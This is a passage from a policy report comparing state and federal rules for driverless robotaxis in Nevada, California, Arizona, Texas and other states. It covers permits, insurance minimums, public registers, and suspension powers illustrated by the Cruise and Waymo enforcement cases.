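| Uber | Stop offering the cars in its app | Immediately | Controls the rides, not the cars |
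| NTA | Suspend the permit for up to 60 days | At any time, under its regulations | The statute may not allow it for a software problem |
| Nevada DMV | Fine the company | No set timetable | Chapter 482A contains no express power to suspend a robotaxi fleet |
| NHTSA | Investigate and seek a recall | Often months | A recall may not take the cars off the road |

The NTA's regulations look like the best public tool. Under NAC 706B.315, the NTA may suspend any permit for up to 60 days for "good cause", which means anything that endangers or may endanger public safety. The rule doesn't require a wilful violation or exclude problems with the technology.

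A company could argue that the NTA can't use a regulation to give itself a suspension power that lawmakers withheld, especially since NRS 706B.080(2) bars its regulations from covering chapter 482A matters. The NTA could reply that the statute limits punishment for violations, while a short suspension protects the public as officials find out what went wrong. That distinction is sensible, but the statute lists suspension among the penalties, so the text favors the company. The NTA could still suspend first and defend the decision later, which might be enough to stop paid rides during an emergency.

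Even a valid suspension might not take the cars off the streets. Motional could keep running them empty or give free rides, since neither requires an NTA permit. Uber could also go back to paid rides with a Motional employee in each car, under the 2021 rules for monitored vehicles. That might be a reasonable compromise if the fault is one an attentive employee could correct.

The DMV has less power to act against a robotaxi company than its authority over the technology suggests. Its regulations let it suspend the licence of a certification facility, in some cases before a hearing, but give it no similar power over a company that runs robotaxis. The DMV could fine Motional for running driverless cars that can't reach a minimal risk condition, but an unsafe lane change wouldn't prove that the cars lacked this ability. California's regulators, by comparison, can suspend or restrict a company's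 permit.

NHTSA has more expertise and national reach, but its investigations take time. It began investigating Avride, another self-driving developer, on 6 May 2026 after 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The agency was concerned about cars changing lanes into the path of other vehicles, much like the Ioniq 5 in the example. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, NHTSA received Avride's recall of 223 vehicles on 20 August, 106 days after the investigation began. Avride was to update all the affected vehicles by the end of August.

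A recall may also fail to fix the problem. Waymo said that by 17 November 2025 it had finished installing software to stop its cars from passing school buses that were letting children on or off. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened a query into whether the fix had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents occurred after 17 November 2025, although Waymo had reported no collisions when it filed the recall.

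How soon NHTSA acts after a crash depends partly on whether the company chooses to contact it directly. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, which seek a three-year extension of crash reporting, explain why the agency lengthened the reporting deadline for the worst crashes from one day to five. Its staff often didn't follow up on a report for several days anyway, and most companies contacted the agency immediately after a particularly noteworthy crash.

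## How do California's rules differ?

A California state agency must be satisfied that a robotaxi is safe enough before it runs without a driver, whereas Nevada accepts the company's own certification. A company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (California DMV) to put the car on the road and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers for money. Waymo took almost five years to go from testing driverless cars to charging for driverless rides. California can also restrict a service within days, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways.

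### Two agencies and three stages

The DMV's authority comes from a 2012 state law. The DMV issues permits in three stages: testing with a safety driver, driverless testing and *deployment*, which includes any service that charges the public. The CPUC licenses companies that carry people for pay, and its permissions build on the DMV's.

| Stage | DMV permit | CPUC programme | May the company charge fares? |
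|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | Drivered testing | Drivered Pilot | No |
| Testing without one | Driverless testing | Driverless Pilot | No |
| Commercial service | Deployment | Drivered or Driverless Deployment | Yes |

The CPUC set up the two pilots in 2018. It announced the two fare-charging programmes on 19 November 2020 (CPUC, 2020). Both fare-charging programmes require a DMV deployment permit, according to the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*.

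On 28 February 2022, the CPUC issued its first fare permits, which let Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for rides with a safety driver aboard (CPUC, 2022). Inside Global Tech's *CPUC Issues Its First Autonomous Vehicle Drivered Deployment Permits* (2022) reports that Cruise could carry paying passengers only between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., on selected San Francisco streets, at up to 30 mph. Waymo could drive at any hour and at up to 65 mph, but neither company could operate in heavy rain or fog.

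### What an applicant must show

The California DMV published the first draft of its current rules on 25 April 2025 and held a public hearing in San Francisco on 10 June, according to its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*. It revised the text that December and adopted the final rules on 28 April 2026, with some duties starting on 1 July.

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers the first two stages. To test with a safety driver, a company needs $5 million of insurance or equivalent security, trained drivers and prior testing under controlled conditions. It must also pay $3,600 for up to ten cars and submit a detailed description of its safety case. The DMV has ten business days to confirm receipt of the documents, but no deadline for reviewing them.

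Before driverless testing, the company must drive 50,000 autonomous miles under the first permit, on public roads throughout the design domain it wants to use. It must report its crashes, hard braking and system failures, list the weather and road conditions its cars can't handle, and explain how the cars reach a minimal risk condition. It must also send local authorities a list of the roads it will use, along with the hours and the number of cars.

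California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* then requires another 50,000 miles, this time under the driverless testing permit. The application includes data on *immobilisations*, in which a car stops in a live traffic lane and someone has to retrieve or drive it. The company must certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside the approved domain and that they record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before any collision.

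California's DMV has 30 business days to say whether a deployment application is complete and another 30 to point out deficiencies. It can't approve driverless deployment until 30 days after it has notified the public. It must also be satisfied that the cars don't pose an "unreasonable risk". That is close to the standard in Motional's safety case, so the DMV would have to agree with Motional's managers that the cars are safe enough.

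California's DMV still relies mainly on the company's evidence. It may consult outside experts about the safety case, but the deployment rules don't require the car to pass a driving test in front of a state examiner.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) requires a company to have a carrier permit, insurance and a Passenger Safety Plan. The plan explains how riders will find the right car, reach a human during the trip and get help if someone threatens them, and how this will work for disabled passengers. The commissioners vote on a company's first application to charge fares for driverless rides, and staff decide on later changes.

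### How long Waymo took, and who holds full permission

*Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California* (Billington, 2018) reported on 2 November 2018 that Waymo had received its driverless testing permit. On 10 August 2023, four years and nine months later, the CPUC allowed Waymo to charge for driverless rides. It took that long partly because of the state of the technology and partly because the CPUC had no programme for driverless fares until late 2020.

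The CPUC's own share of the wait is easier to measure. Huneycutt (2026), in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, lists four requests from Waymo:

| What Waymo wanted | Filed | Approved | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First driverless fares, in San Francisco and part of San Mateo County | 12 December 2022 | 10 August 2023 | 241 |
| Parts of the Los Angeles area and more of the San Francisco Peninsula | 19 January 2024 | 1 March 2024 | 42 |
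| More of the Bay Area, including San José | 26 March 2025 | 19 May 2025 | 54 |
| More of Northern and Southern California, and a new vehicle, the Ojai | 28 January 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 198 |

In Nevada, Aviari went from filing to approval in 41 days, about as long as Waymo's quickest *expansion* in California.

Objectors failed in the latest California case, as the taxi companies had in Las Vegas. San Diego's transit agency worried that stalled cars would block its buses and trolleys. It also raised concerns about the effect on taxis and the lack of local control. CPUC staff replied that safe driving was the DMV's responsibility and that the other issues belonged in a general rulemaking. California cities get advance notice of driverless cars but, like Clark County, cannot block them.

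Waymo holds both final permits. It is the only company with a DMV deployment permit, according to a 2026 California State Assembly committee paper. The California DMV's older *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* also lists deployment permits for Mercedes-Benz and the delivery robot developer Nuro as of March 2025. Neither appears in the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Program Permits Issued*, so on those records neither could sell robotaxi rides. The CPUC list shows only pilot permits for Zoox and doesn't mention Tesla, but it is undated and still includes Cruise, so it doesn't show for certain what Zoox and Tesla hold in December 2026.

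### Traffic offences without a driver

Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" to the company. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to an employee who comes to the scene. The company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review because the driving looked dangerous.

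California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes these notices as a way for police to "cite" companies, but the regulation on them doesn't include a fine. The offence goes to the DMV, which controls the company's permit and may then demand video and sensor data. The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit if it finds that the cars pose an unreasonable risk.

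California's notices may be more useful than a fine, because ten notices for the same unsafe lane change could show the DMV that the whole fleet has a fault. In Nevada, an officer can only try to ticket the company, and no rule requires anyone to send the ticket to the state's DMV.

### The suspension of Cruise in 2023

Cruise won its permission to charge for driverless rides on the same day as Waymo, 10 August 2023. It lost it 75 days later.

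On 2 October, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On 24 October, the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless testing permits. It found that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, because its staff had not at first disclosed the dragging. Cruise maintained that it had shown officials the full video.

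Cruise could still test with safety drivers, but the CPUC also suspended its passenger permits. The company never returned to driverless service in California, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

The crash also shows a weakness in Nevada's minimal risk requirement. The Cruise car dragged the woman while pulling over to a safer stopping place, because its software had not detected that she was under it. A company could truthfully certify that its cars can pull over and stop, even if they sometimes do so when it is unsafe.

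### The freeway order of 11 November 2026

Before the 2026 revision, the DMV's deployment rules provided for suspending or revoking a permit but not for restricting it. The new rules let the agency cut a company's fleet, area or hours, or require an employee in the car. The agency can do so immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard", meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation is finished.

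Two incidents involving Waymo soon tested the new power. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down.

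California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, six days after the first incident, but the order became public only on the 17th. It applies to both the deployment and driverless testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo could still serve city streets, and it could test on freeways with a person behind the wheel.

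The agency said it banned Waymo from freeways because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incident caused no collisions or injuries, called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said it was working with the state to resume freeway driving.

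The record supports the DMV on construction zones. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May 2026, and its recall report to NHTSA in June described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones. The company also cites 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, but that figure is an average over all its driverless miles, so it could be correct even if the cars had a dangerous weakness in one setting.

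Waymo then stopped all US freeway rides, which it had offered in five areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Las Vegas wasn't among them, so passengers there would have noticed no change.

To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must send the DMV data showing that it has fixed the problem. The DMV gave no timetable. Waymo could also request a hearing within five days of receiving the order. The DMV would have to hold the hearing within 21 days of the request, but the restriction would stay in force in the meantime. The rules also let the DMV immediately suspend any cars under an open federal recall of their driving system.

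### Motional's Las Vegas service under California's rules

Motional is not new to California. The DMV's March 2025 list shows it with a permit to test with a safety driver, and the undated CPUC list gives it a Drivered Pilot permit. If it still holds both, it could give free, supervised rides there. To copy its Las Vegas service in, say, Los Angeles, it would have to go through four more steps:

1. Drive 50,000 supervised miles throughout the planned area, then get the DMV's permission to remove the safety driver.
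2. Drive another 50,000 miles under the driverless testing permit without charging the public.
3. Apply for the deployment permit and wait out the 30-day public notice.
4. Submit a Passenger Safety Plan and win a vote of the CPUC's commissioners.

Motional has driven more than one million miles in Las Vegas, but they would apparently not count towards these minimums. The rules require miles driven under a California permit, and only makers of heavy vehicles may substitute some miles from other states. Motional could still use its Nevada experience as evidence in its safety case.

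The driving would take less time than the public notice and reviews. Twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day would finish each 50,000-mile stage in 25 days. If the CPUC took as long as it did to review Waymo's first application, the driving, the public notice and the CPUC's review would take 321 days in total, not counting the time the DMV would need to review the two applications.

California also allows no fares during testing, and under its 2026 rules a company must complete driverless testing before it can apply for deployment. Motional would therefore have had to test driverless cars there before it could sell supervised rides like those it began with in Las Vegas.

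Motional's arrangement with Uber might also need to change. According to Huneycutt, the *carrier* must hold the DMV deployment permit. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposal by one of the CPUC's commissioners, notes that carriers must own or lease the vehicles they list. An Uber subsidiary that only connected riders to Motional's cars would fit these rules poorly. It would be simpler for Motional to be the carrier and find its customers through Uber.

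Once its cars were in service, Motional would have to send the DMV quarterly reports on each car's autonomous miles and on every immobilisation. It would also have to send the full crash reports it files with NHTSA, including any details withheld from the public version. Officials could then calculate a crash rate, which they can't do from the federal files alone. Some mileage figures are also public. According to the State Assembly's paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California from 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, more than half of them with passengers.

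In California, Motional would have to answer firefighters' calls within 30 seconds and, within two minutes of an official's message, order its cars to leave or avoid an emergency area. Nevada's requirement of a 24-hour contact is less strict.

In California, Motional would need DMV approval for any change to its permitted area, road types or hours, any new vehicle model, and any increase of more than 15 mph in top speed. Each application requires an updated safety case and 25,000 test miles under the intended operating conditions. If Motional's permit covered only its current hours of noon to 10 p.m., it would have to go through this process to offer morning rides. It could avoid that by seeking approval for all hours at the start.

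### Is the extra scrutiny worth the delay?

The main safety argument for California's system is that someone other than the company judges the evidence before the driver's seat is empty. The stages also limit the damage from a mistake, because a car has to drive 50,000 miles with a person ready to brake before it drives without one.

But the two cases of enforcement count against this argument. Cruise and Waymo both passed every stage, and the reviews didn't prevent the dragging in San Francisco or the drives into closed work zones. In both cases, the DMV's power to act afterwards protected the public. The early stages can still weed out poor systems, although this is hard to see because those systems never reach the public. Nevada's lawmakers could copy the power to restrict a service quickly without copying the long approval process.

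The complaint that the system is slow has some support. Inside Global Tech's analysis of the 2026 rules warns that companies may have to allow for regulatory delay whenever they change their operations or technology. Delay also makes roads less safe if robotaxis crash less often than people do, which is why Mothers Against Drunk Driving backed Waymo's latest expansion. However, Jeff Farrah, who heads the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, welcomed the new rules as "a clear, workable path to test and deploy", according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

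Waymo's latest expansion is the best evidence of duplication. The DMV approved the new areas and the Ojai on 21 November 2025, but Waymo couldn't charge for driverless rides in them until 14 August 2026, almost nine months later. Waymo itself took 68 of those 266 days to file with the CPUC. CPUC staff then took 93 days to ask for more information about how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders when service breaks down. Both questions are reasonable for a passenger regulator, but the CPUC could have asked them while the DMV was still reviewing the cars.

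The CPUC has acknowledged part of the problem in Baker's proposal of 4 September 2026, which describes the administrative burden of handling routine exemptions one by one. Zoox, for example, needed an exemption from an inspection list that includes windscreen wipers and rear-view mirrors, which its vehicle doesn't have. The proposal would drop that requirement and let staff approve other routine exemptions, but it would keep the two-agency system.

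## How do Arizona, Texas and other states compare?

Arizona and Texas, like Nevada, let a company vouch for the safety of its own driverless cars. Neither state requires a special permit to sell driverless rides; an ordinary ride-hailing permit is enough. Since 28 May 2026 Texas has also required a state authorisation, but officials must grant it to any company that files a complete application. Nevada regulates the technology about as lightly as these two states but regulates the ride business more strictly. In California, by contrast, officials judge the safety evidence themselves.

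### Where the public can ride

By December 2026, people could ride in driverless cars in at least eight states. Waymo has the widest reach. It opened in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in early September, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

| State | Where | Main companies |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Phoenix area | Waymo |
| California | San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, San Diego | Waymo |
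| Colorado | Denver | Waymo |
| Florida | Miami, Orlando, Tampa | Waymo |
| Georgia | Atlanta | Waymo |
| Nevada | Las Vegas | Motional, Waymo, Zoox |
| Tennessee | Nashville | Waymo |
| Texas | Austin, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio | Tesla, Waymo, Zoox |

A launch date can mean the day a service starts carrying people from a waiting list or the day it opens to anyone with the app. In Dallas, Waymo started with people from its waiting list in February 2026. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reported on 4 August that it had carried nearly 150,000 of them before letting anyone with the app ride. Waymo opened to anyone with the app in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October.

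Motional may be heading for Texas too. The City of Austin's web page on autonomous vehicles lists Tesla, Waymo and Zoox as deployed there and Motional as mapping, the stage before testing.

### Arizona: two documents and a ride-hailing permit

Arizona's rules began as orders from the governor. Doug Ducey signed the first in 2015 and updated it in March 2018, and lawmakers wrote much of the second order into state law in 2021, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*. The department handles the filings.

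A company needs to submit two documents before it runs a car with nobody to drive it, under the Arizona Legislature's *28-9702. Operation of autonomous vehicles*. One is a plan for how police should deal with the car, which must follow a protocol that the state's Department of Public Safety issued in May 2018. The other is a written statement in which the company acknowledges that:

- the car complies with federal law and carries any federal labels it needs;
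- it will achieve a minimal risk condition if its driving system fails;
- it can obey Arizona's traffic laws, and the company may get the ticket if it doesn't;
- it meets the state's title, registration, licensing and insurance requirements.

The statute doesn't require ADOT to approve either document. If a company doesn't file them, ADOT can immediately order it to stop, but only until it does. Some accounts of the process still use the word "approval". For example, ABC15 Arizona's *Tesla gains ADOT approval to test autonomous vehicles in Arizona* (2025) describes a self-certification that Tesla submitted on 19 September 2025 for testing with safety drivers.

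Arizona requires robotaxi companies to have a police plan and to accept in writing that they may be ticketed. Nevada's robotaxi statutes don't require a police plan, although Motional wrote one, and they leave some doubt about who gets a ticket.

To sell rides in Arizona, the company follows the same rules as a ride-hailing business with human drivers, except those that make sense only for a human, such as a background check on the driver (Counsel Stack, *§ 28-9704 — On-demand autonomous vehicle networks*, 2026). The state introduced the ride-hailing permit in 2015 with a three-year term and a $1,000 fee, according to ADOT's *House Bill 2135*. ADOT's 2025 conference slides list further duties for ride-hailing companies, including showing the licence plate number and disclosing fees in the app.

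The Arizona Legislature's *28-4038. Transportation network services; financial responsibility requirements; survey* requires ride-hailing insurance of at least $1 million per incident with a passenger in the car and $250,000 while the car is providing the service without one. The section refers throughout to a human driver, so applying it to robotaxis is an inference, though a natural one. Nevada requires $1.5 million from the moment the company accepts the ride request. The minimum cover for a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi on its way to a pick-up could therefore be six times as high in Las Vegas as in Phoenix.

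Arizona's cities and counties have even less power over autonomous vehicles than Nevada's. They may not impose any tax, fee, for-hire rule "or other requirement" on the vehicles or their operators, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 28-9706 — Autonomous vehicles; fees prohibited; exceptions; enforcement* (2026). Arizona's public airports may charge reasonable fees consistent with those they charge similar services. Harry Reid airport has more freedom because Nevada also lets airports set "any other requirement."

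### How Arizona can take a car off the road

ADOT has a power that Nevada's DMV lacks, because it can suspend a car's registration or restrict its operation for safety reasons. Justia's *28-9708. Enforcement* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. ADOT finds evidence that a car is probably "not in safe mechanical condition" and likely to endanger people, and asks the company for information. The company may answer with documents, a meeting or a demonstration.
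2. If ADOT still considers the car dangerous, it sends a notice with its reasons and a deadline for fixing the problem.
3. The company certifies that it has fixed the problem and explains how.
4. If the company misses the deadline, or ADOT finds the certification untrue, ADOT suspends or restricts the car.

A company could argue that the word "mechanical" excludes software faults. That argument looks weak because the same section lists changes to the automated driving system as one way to fix the problem. A more practical difficulty is that the section deals with "an autonomous vehicle" and its registration, so if 500 cars had the same fault, ADOT might have to show that each one was unsafe.

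A company that disputes ADOT's finding has ten days to request a hearing, which must take place within 60 days of the request. There is no emergency procedure for a car that has already hurt someone.

### Texas before and after Senate Bill 2807

Until recently, a company could run driverless cars in Texas without telling the state, as long as the cars could obey traffic law, recorded their trips, met federal standards, and had Texas registration and insurance. The Texas Tribune (2023) reported that Austin had about 125 autonomous vehicles that October, according to a city memorandum, but that the statewide number was unclear.

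The Texas Legislature changed this in 2025 with *S.B. No. 2807*, which passed the Senate 30–1 and the House 96–42. To take effect immediately, the bill needed the votes of two thirds of all members in each chamber, and the House vote was four short of the 100 required. It took effect on 1 September 2025 instead, but the state couldn't enforce it until 90 days after its agencies had finished their rules. The last rules came into force on 27 February 2026, almost three months after the date lawmakers had set for adopting them, so the requirement became enforceable on 28 May.

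EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) links the stricter rules to cases in which robotaxis had blocked first responders.

A company now needs an authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) to carry people or goods commercially without a human driver. It gives its contact details and describes its vehicles. It, or the manufacturer, also acknowledges that each vehicle:

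- can comply with Texas traffic law;
- has a recording device fitted by the manufacturer;
- has a driving system that complies with federal law, including the safety standards;
- can reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails;
- has a Texas title and registration;
- has the required insurance.

The company must also certify that it has given the Department of Public Safety a plan for emergency crews. The plan explains how to reach a support specialist while the car is running, how to tow the car safely and how to tell whether the system is engaged.

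TxDMV checks that the application is complete. If it is, the department "shall approve" it, so officials could not refuse it because they doubted that the cars were safe. The authorisation has no fee or expiry date, according to TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, though the company must report material changes within 30 days. Running a commercial service without the authorisation is a crime, and each day counts as a separate offence.

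The Texas test, "in furtherance of a commercial enterprise", is probably wider than Nevada's "for compensation". A company that gave free driverless rides to attract customers would be advancing its business, so it would probably need authorisation in Texas, but it would not need an NTA permit in Nevada. A test drive with no passengers or cargo seems to fall outside the Texas statute, although TxDMV describes the requirement more broadly.

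Paid rides also need a ride-hailing permit from the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation. Texas law is much clearer than Nevada's about partnerships. A ride-hailing company with a permit may use automated vehicles that it owns or that another company runs "under a contract" with it. If Motional brought its Ioniq 5s to Austin, it could get the authorisation for the cars, and Uber could sell the rides under its ordinary permit, without a separate permit for a subsidiary like Aviari.

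The act applies the insurance rules for ride-hailing drivers to robotaxis. Those rules, in chapter 1954 of the state's Insurance Code, require $1 million of coverage per incident during a ride. The act also exempts robotaxis from the rule that a ride-hailing car must have four doors, which helps Tesla's two-door Cybercab.

The act bars local governments from imposing "a franchise or other regulation" on the operation of automated vehicles, and it bars state agencies from discriminating against these vehicles.

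### What the Texas register reveals

Under the Texas authorisation, companies list their active vehicles with TxDMV, and anyone can look them up. The first figures, on 28 May, showed that Tesla had 42 vehicles almost a year after launching its robotaxi service in the state, while Waymo had 577, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). Quartz (2026) reported 317 vehicles for Avride, 47 for the self-driving developer Nuro and 35 for Zoox.

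| Date in 2026 | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 577 | 42 |
| 17 November | 1,321 | 1,507 |

Tesla took the lead on 17 November by adding 200 Cybercabs and one Model Y in a single batch, according to IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Cybercabs then made up just over half of the vehicles on its Texas list.

A car on the list isn't necessarily carrying passengers or driving without a safety monitor. When Tesla had 773 Cybercabs on the list, the public could ride in them only in Austin. Avride ranked second in May, but the crashes that led NHTSA to investigate the company had all happened with a safety monitor in the driver's seat.

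The Associated Press' *Tesla launches steering-wheel-free Cybercabs in Austin* (2026) notes that passengers have no way to control the cars in an emergency. Tesla's self-certification in Texas also depends on its federal one, because to list the Cybercabs it relies on a statement that they comply with federal law. NHTSA was still examining how Tesla could certify that compliance, but the Texas statute doesn't require TxDMV to wait for the result.

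The register includes complaints only once they are closed. Platform Aeronaut's *Texas registry* (2026), a commercial copy of the state's records, shows that TxDMV authorised Waymo on 5 May and had published no closed complaints about it by 1 September. Complaints may still have been open then, so this is weak evidence of how the cars behaved over the summer.

Texas DPS's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists emergency plans from 16 companies, including several truck developers. This list is easy to confuse with the register, but a plan is only one part of an application. Motional isn't on the list and doesn't need to be while it is only mapping Austin with people at the wheel.

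### When Texas may suspend a service

TxDMV can act immediately when a company fails to update its paperwork or send a requested document, but it has to move more slowly when the cars are dangerous.

For a safety suspension, TxDMV must find that a vehicle is "not in safe operational condition" and endangers the public. A vehicle endangers the public if its operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. TxDMV explains in a handout for police that such injury covers death or a substantial risk of it, serious permanent disfigurement, and the lasting loss of a bodily function. A robotaxi that delayed an ambulance by two minutes might not meet that test, even though trouble with emergency crews was one reason for tightening the rules.

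If the test is met, TxDMV sends the company a notice with its evidence and a reasonable period to correct the fault. A company that fixes the problem and certifies how it did so avoids any penalty. Otherwise, TxDMV issues a decision to suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation. The company then has ten days to request a review and the department has another ten to complete it, and the suspension takes effect only after that.

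California barred Waymo from freeways six days after its cars entered a construction zone. Texas couldn't have done the same, because a company that contests a decision there can keep driving for up to 20 days after the correction period ends. The company can then demand a hearing before a separate state office, and it automatically regains its authorisation if that office doesn't hold the hearing within 60 days.

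If the hypothetical lane-change crash on the Strip happened in Austin instead, a broken wrist might not count as serious bodily injury, but TxDMV could argue that the next such lane change was likely to cause one. Motional would probably update its software and certify the fix before any suspension began. That may be the best result if the fix works, but the cars can carry passengers in the meantime unless Motional or Uber decides to stop them.

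Police still have their ordinary powers on the road. In Texas, any ticket goes to the holder of the authorisation or, if the car runs without one, to its owner.

### Georgia, Florida, Tennessee and Colorado

These four states passed their main laws between 2017 and 2019, before any of them had a robotaxi service like today's. Later amendments may have changed some details.

Georgia's Senate Bill 219 of 2017 lets a fully autonomous car run without a human driver if it can obey traffic law and reach a minimal risk condition, meets federal standards, and is insured and properly registered. Tennessee's Automated Vehicles Act, from the same year, is similar but requires $5 million of liability insurance, more than three times Nevada's minimum for paid rides.

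Florida's House Bill 311 of 2019 is closest to Arizona's law. It doesn't require a licensed human operator in a fully autonomous vehicle, and it allows ride networks of such vehicles with at least $1 million of liability coverage. It also stops cities and counties from taxing or licensing them, except for airport charges.

Colorado's Senate Bill 213 of 2017 requires no special permission for a driving system that can comply with every state and federal law that applies to it. Otherwise, the system needs approval from the State Patrol and the Department of Transportation.

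These acts allow a car to operate only if it has certain capabilities, and they mostly leave the company to judge whether it does. None of them sets up a review of driving evidence like California's.

### Nevada beside California, Arizona and Texas

| | Nevada | California | Arizona | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who allows driverless running? | DMV accepts the company's certification | DMV grants a permit | Nobody has to; the company files two documents | TxDMV, which must approve a complete application |
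| Who judges the driving? | The company | The DMV, on the company's evidence | The company | The company |
| Permit for paid rides | Special robotaxi permit from the NTA | Special robotaxi permit from the CPUC | Ordinary ride-hailing permit | Ordinary ride-hailing permit |
| Fleet cap | In each company's NTA approval | No general cap, but the DMV can cut a fleet | None in the robotaxi law | None in the robotaxi law |
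| Minimum insurance | $1.5 million per crash during rides | $5 million | $1 million with a passenger aboard, if the ride-hailing rule applies | $1 million during rides |
| Local powers | General traffic rules, business licences, land use, airport access | Advance notice, but no veto | No special taxes, fees or rules; airports may charge | No regulation of automated vehicles |
| Public data from the state | Permit papers with redactions, combined crash figures | Some mileage and safety data | A list of companies | Companies, vehicles and closed complaints |
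| Power to suspend for unsafe driving | Doubtful | Immediate in an emergency | After notice and a chance to fix the fault | The same, and only for a risk of serious injury |

Nevada's extra requirements apply to the company that sells the ride. To use its 1,507 Texas cars in Las Vegas, Tesla would have to pay a $150,000 application fee and then an annual charge based on revenue, whereas the Texas authorisation is free. Waymo's Nevada approval is limited to 1,000 cars, fewer than it already has in Texas, where it can add cars by updating a list.

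Riders benefit from Nevada's extra requirements, which include filed fares, an app check by state staff and a regulator that handles complaints. But the requirements don't include a test of how a car drives, so a company that found Nevada's process demanding might still have faced no more questions about its software than it would in Phoenix.

Nevada is the least strict of the four states on some points. Its statutes don't require a plan for emergency crews, and they don't expressly allow its DMV to suspend a robotaxi service.

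The Texas register would be the easiest thing for Nevada to copy. A Nevada version would show how many cars Motional has put into service in Las Vegas, which neither Motional nor Uber has disclosed. If it also listed the permit each car operates under, it would show whether the rides depend on Aviari. Texas publishes its list without asking companies for more evidence or making them wait for a review. Nevada's confidentiality rules are an obstacle, so publishing a similar list would probably require legislation.

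### Do stricter rules make robotaxis safer, or just slower to arrive?

Supporters of light rules rely heavily on Arizona as an example. The Goldwater Institute, a free-market think tank in Phoenix, calls the state the country's most successful for autonomous vehicles and credits its predictable rules. It cites one company's 20 million driverless miles in Arizona by September 2024 and 78% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers.

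Those are good results for the company, but they compare robotaxis with human drivers, so they don't measure the effect of the law. To show that light rules work as well as strict ones, the institute would have to compare robotaxis in Arizona with similar robotaxis in a state like California. The institute also campaigns for the regulatory model it is assessing, which is a reason to look for confirmation elsewhere.

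The evidence on delay is somewhat better. On 14 August 2026, California gave Waymo permission to charge for driverless rides in San Diego (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*). Waymo opened to the public there less than three weeks later, which suggests it was ready and waiting for the permit. Yet it opened in Tampa and Denver at the same time, so San Diego didn't open later than these cities in less strict states. Waymo may have preferred to launch all three together, in which case the permit delayed it less than the dates imply.

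Strict rules haven't kept Waymo's California service small either. In late October, it added nearly 250 square miles to its service areas across three places in California, plus Nashville and Orlando (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). A large company with a mature system can absorb the cost of California's process. Tesla chose Texas for its first large fleet, which fits the idea that rules matter more to a newcomer, but its factory and headquarters are also there.

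Comparing safety across states is harder still. Companies tend to start where the weather is dry and the streets are wide, so Phoenix would probably have a better crash record than San Francisco under identical laws. The companies also differ, and a state that attracts newer, less proven systems might look dangerous even if its rules were sensible.

One state's rules can affect passengers in others. Waymo passengers in Phoenix benefit from fixes the company made to meet California's requirements. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in every market after California's freeway order in November (Weaver, 2026, *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets*). If that prevented a crash in Texas or Florida, a simple comparison of states would credit that state instead of California.

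Data is also scarce. NHTSA publishes crashes without mileage, the Texas register lists cars but not miles, and Arizona's driverless filing requires neither. Companies sometimes publish their own mileage. Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, cited by IT之家, gives 608,130 miles without a safety monitor in Dallas between 22 January and 18 October 2026. Like Motional's mileage, that is far too little to show anything about deaths.

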